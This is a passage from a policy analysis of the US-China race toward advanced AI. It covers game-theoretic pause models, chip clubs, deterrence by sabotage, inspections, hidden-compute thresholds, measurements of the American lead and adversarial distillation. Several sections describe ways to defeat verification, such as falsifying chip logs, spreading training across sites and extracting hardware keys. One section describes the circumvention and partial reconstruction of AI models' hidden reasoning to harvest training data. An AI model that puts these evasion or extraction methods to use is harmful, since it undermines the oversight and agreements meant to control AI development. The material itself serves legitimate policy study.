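In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk instead depends on the winner's precautions. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 percent. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Pausing means working more slowly at maximum safety, so a pausing state can still win. For two well-informed, evenly matched enemies, the formulas imply a race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other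 races. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

With a clear leader, the same formulas can produce restraint on one side only. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides behaved alike. Once disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, because even if the follower races, the leader still has a 62 percent chance of finishing first. The follower keeps racing until disaster is about 3.6 times as bad, so between those two points the leader pauses alone. Bessent fears this outcome, but in this model the leader chooses it knowingly and for good reason.

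Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and new government safety institutes. The government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, and a state gives up far less by setting up an institute than by halting development. Hegseth's and Trump's later remarks suggest that the present administration puts the risk well below any threshold for restraint. This might change if the risk builds up as development continues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding such cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

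### Repetition and punishment

Rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation by punishing cheating, provided they don't know which round is the last and both care enough about the future. If they do know, both will cheat in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Abraham and colleagues give each round some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. In rounds without AGI, the countries earn ordinary returns on their progress. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, developing carefully until the other accelerates and then accelerating for good. For example, with the earlier numbers and *c* = 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, a round without AGI earns each country 2 if both are careful and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone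 earns 3. Under their condition, cooperation then lasts if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50 percent.

A round is in effect the time a state needs to discover cheating and respond. If that takes a month instead of a year, AGI is less likely to arrive before the state can respond, so better monitoring makes punishment a stronger threat. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer. It is also less credible because a permanent race hurts the country that imposes it. After a violation, both countries might prefer to forgive and start again, and a country that expects forgiveness has less reason to avoid cheating.

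### Coalitions and the states outside them

A bargain between two powers can also fail because of third countries. Economists have studied this mainly for climate change, where the obstacles are leakage, in which emissions move to countries outside the agreement, and free riding, in which countries benefit from others' emission cuts without making any. No world government can enforce a treaty, so it lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, and found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem.

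Suppose ten identical countries can each make a cut that costs the country making it 10 and benefits every country by 3. If three countries acted together, each would receive 9, which is less than the cost, so they don't make the cut. Four countries would receive 12 each, so they do, and none of them leaves because the other three would then stop. A fifth country would net 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out, since the other four continue without it. The coalition therefore stays at four, although each country would net 20 if all ten took part.

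If the benefit of each cut falls to 1.1, the countries making cuts come out ahead only when all ten take part. Any country that left would end the agreement, so full membership is stable, but each country gains only 1. *A Theory of International Co-operation* likewise concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold together all of the world's 200 or so countries only when the gains are small. It identifies deterring free riders as a tighter constraint than making signatories comply.

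AI is an easier case than climate change in that two countries do most of the frontier work, but leakage could do more damage. A factory that moves abroad adds a little to the world's emissions, while a single laboratory that moves to a country outside a halt could build the system that everyone else agreed not to build.

A coalition can grow if it penalises outsiders. In the ten-country example, any penalty above 7 keeps all ten in. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that without penalties, only coalitions making minimal emissions cuts were stable, while small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together. The penalty has to depend on whether a country joins. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimated that carbon taxes at the border would achieve only 3.4 percent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price could, while a club that used border taxes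 to penalise non-members could achieve 33 to 68 percent.

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could form a club of this kind, because together they have most of the equipment, designs and factories essential to making advanced chips. They could accept limits on frontier AI and sell chips only to countries that did the same. Refusing to sell would penalise countries outside the club and leave them less compute for any work that moved there. This would probably be enough to make a country with money and electricity but no chip industry accept the limits.

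China would be much harder to bind because it makes its own chips. Export controls that stay in force whatever China does may slow it down, but they don't reward it for restraint. To reward restraint, the club would have to offer chips in exchange, which means selling a military rival what the club now withholds. Members would also lose sales by withholding chips, so each would prefer to leave that to the others. A club that relied on American technology could hardly punish the United States for leaving.

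### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described how states could restrain each other without a treaty, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, treat sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail. Their examples include corrupting training data and attacking chips with malware like Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

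Sabotage makes building alone less attractive, even for a state with little fear of losing control. At the 5 percent risk in the earlier table, building alone is worth 5 without sabotage. If a sabotaged project loses its owner 2, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds about 71 percent.

The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose an attack is certain to stop the project but may start a war as bad as losing control of AI, with a payoff of −90. A state that can race in reply expects −4.5 from racing, so it will attack only if it puts the chance of war below 5 percent. A state too far behind to race expects −14 and will attack if it puts the chance below about 16 percent. The threat is therefore more believable from a distant follower than from a near-equal, and China is closer to being a near-equal.

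In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, doubts that deterrence by sabotage would stay stable, because each state must be able to see its rivals' projects and damage them. Each project's security would have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. The institute expects this arrangement to carry a high risk of war, but a lower risk of losing control of AI than a national race would.

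Misjudgement increases the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A state might therefore attack a project that was years from success, or enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

### What verification has to cover

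Inspections could give both sides a clearer view, but they must reveal enough for each state to trust the agreement without exposing the other's military secrets. If they expose too much, the inspected state may prefer an arms race. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. It is smallest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on it.

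Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. That claim is doubtful while companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and serve customers. They also suggest keeping training sites separate from military computing, so that inspectors learn less about the armed forces.

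An agreement to halt or slow frontier AI would have to monitor several things, each by different means.

| What to monitor | Methods | What they could establish | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production and sales records, identifiers, factory inspections | How many exist and who holds them | Smuggling, uncounted old stock, secret factories |
| Data centres | Visits, cameras, satellite and infrared images, electricity records | What declared sites contain, and where large hidden sites may be | Small or disguised sites |
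| Large training runs | Activity logs on chips, limits on connections between chips | Whether a site is training a large model | False logs, training spread over many sites |
| Research staff | Interviews, work records, whistleblower programmes | What people are working on, including new methods | Intimidation, staff whom inspectors never meet |

Inspectors could use many of these methods now if governments let them in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) borrows short-notice "challenge inspections" from the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows checks of building designs from nuclear inspectors, who use them to help rule out hidden rooms. It also warns that spreading training over many small sites would make inspections and satellite images less useful. Whistleblowers could still help, because such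 a network would need many accomplices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres, on the grounds that such centres are hard to find. Counting chips as they leave the factory can give a fairly complete record of new ones, but it would miss chips sold before the count began, which would remain a source of error for years.

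Verification methods that rely on the chips themselves need more development. An activity log is reliable evidence only if the chip's owner can't falsify it, and here the owner is a government with physical access to the chip. Choussat and Khoja report the sceptics' view that such a government could extract secret keys from the hardware or alter data with a laser. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that will be ready in time only if research on them starts early, and warns that cheaters with highly capable AI may be very difficult to guard against.

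### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, say that a slowdown could begin before tamper-proof chips are available. In August 2026 they proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to laboratories and data centres, and could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could help the inspectors search them.

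Inspectors with this access could enforce limits that can't be checked by counting chips. By examining the jobs that use the most compute, they could see whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could also limit how long AI systems work unsupervised, or test a model before and after post-training, the later training that develops particular skills. Choussat and Khoja think this could support a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools. They compare it to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases.

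One objection to inspections is espionage, because an inspector who can read a company's code can pass its methods to their own government. Choussat and Khoja reply that little would change, since staff already move between companies and governments can hack networks or coerce employees. But inspectors would have complete and continuous access, far more than the fragments spies get. The leader would lose more than the follower, which would start any later race knowing nearly everything the leader knew. The same access would show each government where the other's laboratories were vulnerable to sabotage.

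Inspectors in known laboratories would also learn little about a secret site. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the compute each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This works best when the suspected cheater does not control the chip makers. For chips made in China, inspectors would need access to the factories as well as the records.

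Muhammad Amir rejects the comparison with nuclear inspections in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes, because data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy. He expects a pause to collapse as soon as one side suspects the other. He prefers crisis lines between governments and human control over lethal decisions, which he thinks each side would want whatever the other did. These are easier to agree on because cheating gains little, but they wouldn't slow frontier development. His objection is strong for algorithms but weaker for chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories.

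### How large a hidden programme would have to be

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheater needs, so the longer a halt lasts, the smaller the stock of chips inspectors must be able to find. Suppose the last large training run before a halt used 200,000 chips for 100 days, or 20 million chip-days. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and that the cheater picks the start date that lets it finish soonest.

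| Hidden chips | Repeat the last run, methods fixed | Repeat the last run, methods improving | A run ten times as large, methods improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 months | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 50,000 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 2,000 | 27 years | 4 years | 6.1 years |

A state gains little advantage by repeating a run its rival has already done, so a state that cheats to win would need a run more like the one in the last column. It would have to hide about 180,000 chips to finish that run within a two-year halt, or about 7,000 to finish it within a five-year halt.

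If the country owns 2 million such chips, 180,000 is 9 percent of its stock. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, they would draw 270 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records should reveal. Seven thousand chips are about a third of one percent of the stock, so a chip count accurate to 1 percent would miss them. They would draw about 10 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres.

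These times may be too long or too short. A halt would probably slow the improvement of methods, because fewer researchers would be publishing and running large experiments. But a cheater could start from a model it already had and improve only its later training, or use AI systems to do the research. A few thousand chips might then matter within months.

Even a small site needs staff, who could expose the programme. Suppose 200 people know about it and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will expose it that year. Where the state watches its researchers closely and punishes leaks harshly, each person's chance might be only 0.2 percent. The programme would then have a 33 percent chance of exposure in one year and an 86 percent chance over five.

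Exposing a hidden programme helps only if the other side still has time to respond. A state that kept 2 million chips through the halt could complete the tenfold run in 100 days even with the old methods, so it could discover a small hidden programme quite late and still overtake it. If it had destroyed most of its chips, a rival's 7,000 hidden chips would be far more dangerous.

But chips kept in reserve also let either state abandon the halt openly and finish a large run within those 100 days. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called this danger "breakout" in 2024 and thought it would make any arms control agreement on superintelligence extremely unstable. Inspectors would notice a breakout almost at once, but the other state could do little except race or attack.

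## Measurements of the American lead and its sources

How much a country loses by slowing AI development unilaterally depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rival has been learning from it. Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few put them almost level.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those figures cover the period to December 2025, but the gap had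 hardly changed by autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Small changes in this gap may not be real, because each score has a margin of error. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress. Epoch's range for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, runs from 142.8 to 147.0, or about three and a half months of progress at that rate.

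The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method and estimates a slightly longer American lead. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber attack, software and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

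The gap varied greatly by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, and 44 percent to 78 percent on translating software between programming languages. CAISI kept the software test private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on it. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look level with models only two months old, although the company admitted a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted.

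The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick them to fit those results, but its initial choice could still have been biased.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with closed models in cyber skills. It ran 70 tests on both kinds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between American models from August and November 2025. UK AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones,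 compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer for simulated multi-step attacks.

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model with the strongest claim to have caught up, also did worse than the best American models on those longer attacks. In July 2026, British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. But K3 did complete the network attack once in ten tries, so it could already attack a small, poorly defended company by itself.

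Users' ratings make the American lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index has Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese counterpart, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. This percentage is easy to misread because such ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated player wins, but their ratio has no meaning. If the leader's rating were 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead would be about 40 points, and users comparing two answers would prefer the leader's about 56 percent of the time. Many everyday requests are also too easy to reveal a difference between two good models.

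Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, down from between 10 and 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. These percentages can't be converted into months, so they don't contradict a lead of half a year.

### Why the measurements disagree

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building web pages and other things users see. The blogger scaling01 then calculated the gap between Kimi K3 and the US frontier in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), with results ranging from about one month to eleven.

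| Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, K3 against the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Chinese trend against American trend | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, K3 against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, Chinese trend against American trend | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, time for the Chinese trend to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 |

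The Epoch rows rest on the blogger's own estimates of K3's and Mythos Preview's scores, because Epoch had not published either.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was even more selective. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but none of the 35 tested cyber or biological skills or work with very long documents. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on a set of hard mathematics problems. By late November, Anthropic's newest model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of that gap may come from new benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had added.

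The last row of the table gives a forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The other rows give backward-looking gaps, which are the time since American models first matched today's best Chinese model. The two measures are equal if both countries advance at the same steady rate, but American progress comes in jumps. Just after a jump, the backward-looking gap may be short even though Chinese developers will need a long time to match the new American model.

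Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models may show this effect. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The forward-looking gap is the relevant measure of how long China would need to catch up if the American industry stopped. But it is a forecast that extends a trend from years when Chinese developers had new American models to learn from.

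Comparing open models with closed ones is a fairly good proxy for comparing China with the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. However, some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and leaving those out may overstate China's lag.

All these figures date models by public release, which probably understates the lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had been using a version since February 24. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because it believes American companies often hold models back for months while Chinese companies rush to release theirs. This adjustment is a judgement, since few laboratories reveal when they finish a model.

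Statements by company heads are less useful than any of these measurements. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, calls China "nanoseconds behind", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening, which is a little more persuasive because it doesn't flatter his company.

### What the compute gap implies

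A lag of about half a year is surprisingly short for companies with so little compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much adversarial distillation shortens the lag. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe the calculation.

IFP starts from a 16 to 1 ratio in compute between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones, including chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It then uses experiments on distilled models to estimate that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch measures.

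A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to having four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the starting compute ratio. With a ratio of 10, the same conversion gives an expected lead of about 11 months. A ratio of 5 gives about 7.5 months, which is nearly the lead that Epoch measures and leaves little difference for distillation to explain. Published ratios vary this much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. But a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5.

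The national shares include many chips that never train a frontier model, so a ratio between laboratories is more suitable. ChinaTalk describes IFP's figure of 16 as a ratio between laboratories, but 80,000 Hours describes it as a ratio between the two countries. A national ratio of 16 would be hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's figures.

Even if IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is right, it doesn't show how fast the lead would widen if American companies blocked all distillation. Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned, so the lead would grow gradually towards 13 months.

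### The evidence on distillation

Distillation helps most with skills that take a lot of compute to learn by trial and error. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. A follower can skip many of the failed attempts by training on the leader's successful answers. It can also use the leader's model to write practice problems, clean training data or grade its own model's work, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains.

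In experiments, distillation produces large but uneven gains. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train much smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 84 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 34 percent and R1 scored 72, while guessing would have scored 25. So distillation can transfer a narrow skill with little compute, but may not transfer all of the larger model's other abilities.

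Based on this and other evidence, Epoch's essay makes a "weak" guess that distillation is worth several times a laboratory's compute across a broad range of skills, though probably less than ten times. IFP's factor of four is within that range, but the two estimates aren't independent, because IFP calibrated its own partly on experiments with R1.

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model. To do so, researchers would have to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. It also concedes that the models' results can't settle the matter. Chinese models do well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles, a pattern that could come from distillation or from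 companies concentrating on profitable skills. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve a weaker one.

The evidence that Chinese companies have collected outputs from American models is much stronger, but most of it comes from the American companies themselves. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate that this was the most detailed of the American companies' reports. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba.

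These quantities are large enough to matter. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to about 6.4 billion. However, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges, leaving about 3 million for Moonshot and DeepSeek together. The February disclosure therefore provides little evidence of how much DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, benefited from Claude.

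Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, it claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account logs, and Toner repeats its figures in her testimony without verifying them. But Anthropic's defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, so it evidently believes the threat is real. The White House, which has a political interest in a similar claim, said that Moonshot trained K3 with distilled data and with banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR.

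### Other ways of learning from the leader

Published ideas spread quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers also know better where to direct their effort once they have seen that something works. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source as saying that DeepSeek might now be making self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

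But American laboratories can also learn from China by reading Chinese papers and inspecting open-weight models, and researchers move in both directions. Even a laboratory that understood a new American method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch's essay therefore argues that copied ideas are unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Training materials get cheaper with time. American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Some months later, sellers often offer the same products more widely and for much less. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same training. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months this saves China.

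Theft of model weights or research secrets could help China more than any of this, but its extent is unknown. To allow for theft, cheaper data and shared ideas, ChinaTalk guesses that drafting as a whole gains China a little more than 6.5 months, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

Knowledge can also spread from one Chinese company to others. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a person at a leading laboratory says that many Chinese laboratories build on DeepSeek's open models instead of training their own from scratch. The newsletter did not verify the claim. If it is true, a company that has never used Claude may still benefit from others' distillation of it, and American companies could slow many Chinese developers by stopping only a few large distillation campaigns.

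China also depends on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. A slowdown by American laboratories would not reduce that supply, and might free more chips for export unless the US government prevented it.

### What Chinese laboratories do for themselves

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic's February announcement also defended American controls on chip exports to China. That is a reason to treat Anthropic's claims with care, but it doesn't refute the allegation of using false accounts. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models.

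Chinese researchers have made discoveries of their own. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. According to Epoch's essay, a shortage of compute pushes laboratories towards such savings, but the side with more chips is still likely to innovate more, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models both came from American companies with plenty of compute.

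China also has many skilled AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, though many of them work in the United States. Those in China could probably work out on their own some of what Chinese companies now copy, but it would take them longer.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that the practice was common enough for him to see a need for a ban. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Another said he thought distillation could bring ByteDance closer to Claude but would make Claude hard to surpass. If the ban holds, ByteDance's next models will show how well a large Chinese company can do without distillation.

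### Whether hiding a model's reasoning has worked

American companies have tried to make distillation harder by hiding the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before an answer. In August 2026 someone found a way around this, which let Chinese companies see the reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to block this method. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

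Both figures come from the companies that built the defences, and neither measures the quality of Chinese models. OpenAI's figure covers attempts by its own testers, who may not know the tricks a determined outsider would try. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, and it expects attackers to find new methods. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data.

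Hidden reasoning can also be partly reconstructed. Researchers have trained a model to work out plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the results. In coding, much of the useful material isn't hidden. Customers can see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs, so a Chinese laboratory can train on those actions and check the code. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where China has gained most from following American models and where it is closest to the United States. The American lead may therefore be least protected in coding, where it is most valuable because coding matters most for AI that helps to build its successors.

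There are early signs that hidden reasoning is affecting Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the loss of visible reasoning, and says the gap could grow to nine months. But the American government tightened its rules on renting chips abroad in the same period, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to compute. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of hidden reasoning from that of reduced access to chips.

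## Projections and wargames of an American slowdown

Nobody has measured how an American slowdown would affect the country's lead over China, but several analysts have tried to estimate it from the figures on compute and drafting. They disagree partly because they assume different limits. Regulation could take 2 percent of a laboratory's compute or three-quarters of it, and only the larger loss could plausibly end the American lead.

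### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In December 2026, ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. The AI Futures Project, Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment had already studied how the United States might pace its laboratories, and IFP had estimated how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk combined the two subjects. It started from an American lead of six to seven months, which it thought would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't benefit from following American laboratories, and considered how two kinds of limit would affect that lead.

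ChinaTalk expects that pacing AI development, by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate research, would erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. It argues that delaying releases would probably leave the true gap unchanged and might even widen it, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. It concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

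The effect of a release delay depends on how much it also slows Chinese progress. The table illustrates this with simple arithmetic and is not a forecast. It assumes an American lead of 6.5 months, measured by release date, and an extra delay of six months for every American model.

| Progress China loses | Lead by release date | Change in lead by completion date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | None |
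| 3 months | 3.5 months | 3 months longer |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 6 months longer |

The American lead, measured by when models are completed, shrinks only if the delay also slows the laboratories' own work, for instance because they earn less and buy fewer chips. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

The bottom row is probably too favourable. Chinese laboratories would still be learning from models already on sale when the delay began, and spies can steal unreleased models. MTS Live's *America First* makes much the same case for acting alone and admits that it is speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public abilities of American ones, and the result would show which row is right.

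Delaying the release of the best models to preserve the American lead would also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can use. IFP warns that a growing gap could concentrate economic power in that company, or give it advantages in hacking and persuasion.

### What a cut in compute would cost

If the relation between compute and the American lead is logarithmic, IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months. Each halving of American compute would therefore shorten the lead by 3.25 months, and a cut to one quarter would shorten it by 6.5 months, which is about the entire measured lead.

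This assumes that drafting stays worth 6.5 months to China however small the gap becomes, which is unlikely because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. The figures in the last column of the table are also arithmetic, but they assume that drafting always recovers half of the gap that compute alone would produce.

| American compute for frontier work | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half the gap |
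|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (16 to 1) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| One half (8 to 1) | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| One quarter (4 to 1) | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |
| One eighth (2 to 1) | 3.3 months | China 3.3 months ahead | 1.6 months |

The last column fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that a limit on compute would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. The bottom figure in the third column makes little sense, since China can't get ahead by copying models worse than its own. But the last column may be too optimistic about the American lead in the short run, because Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already copied. The real result might start near the third column and move towards the last.

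These losses happen only once if a laboratory's total compute keeps growing at the normal rate. A laboratory held to half its usual compute then stays about 3.25 months behind where it would have been. But an absolute limit, such as a ban on training runs larger than today's, would shrink the American lead for as long as it lasted, because American laboratories could improve only through better methods, while Chinese ones gained from both better methods and more chips.

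Even a limit set as a share of compute becomes riskier if China's supply of chips grows faster than America's. For example, if China had a sixteenth of America's compute and that ratio doubled every year, China would reach parity in four years. If American laboratories could use only a quarter of their compute, China would match the amount they could use in two years.

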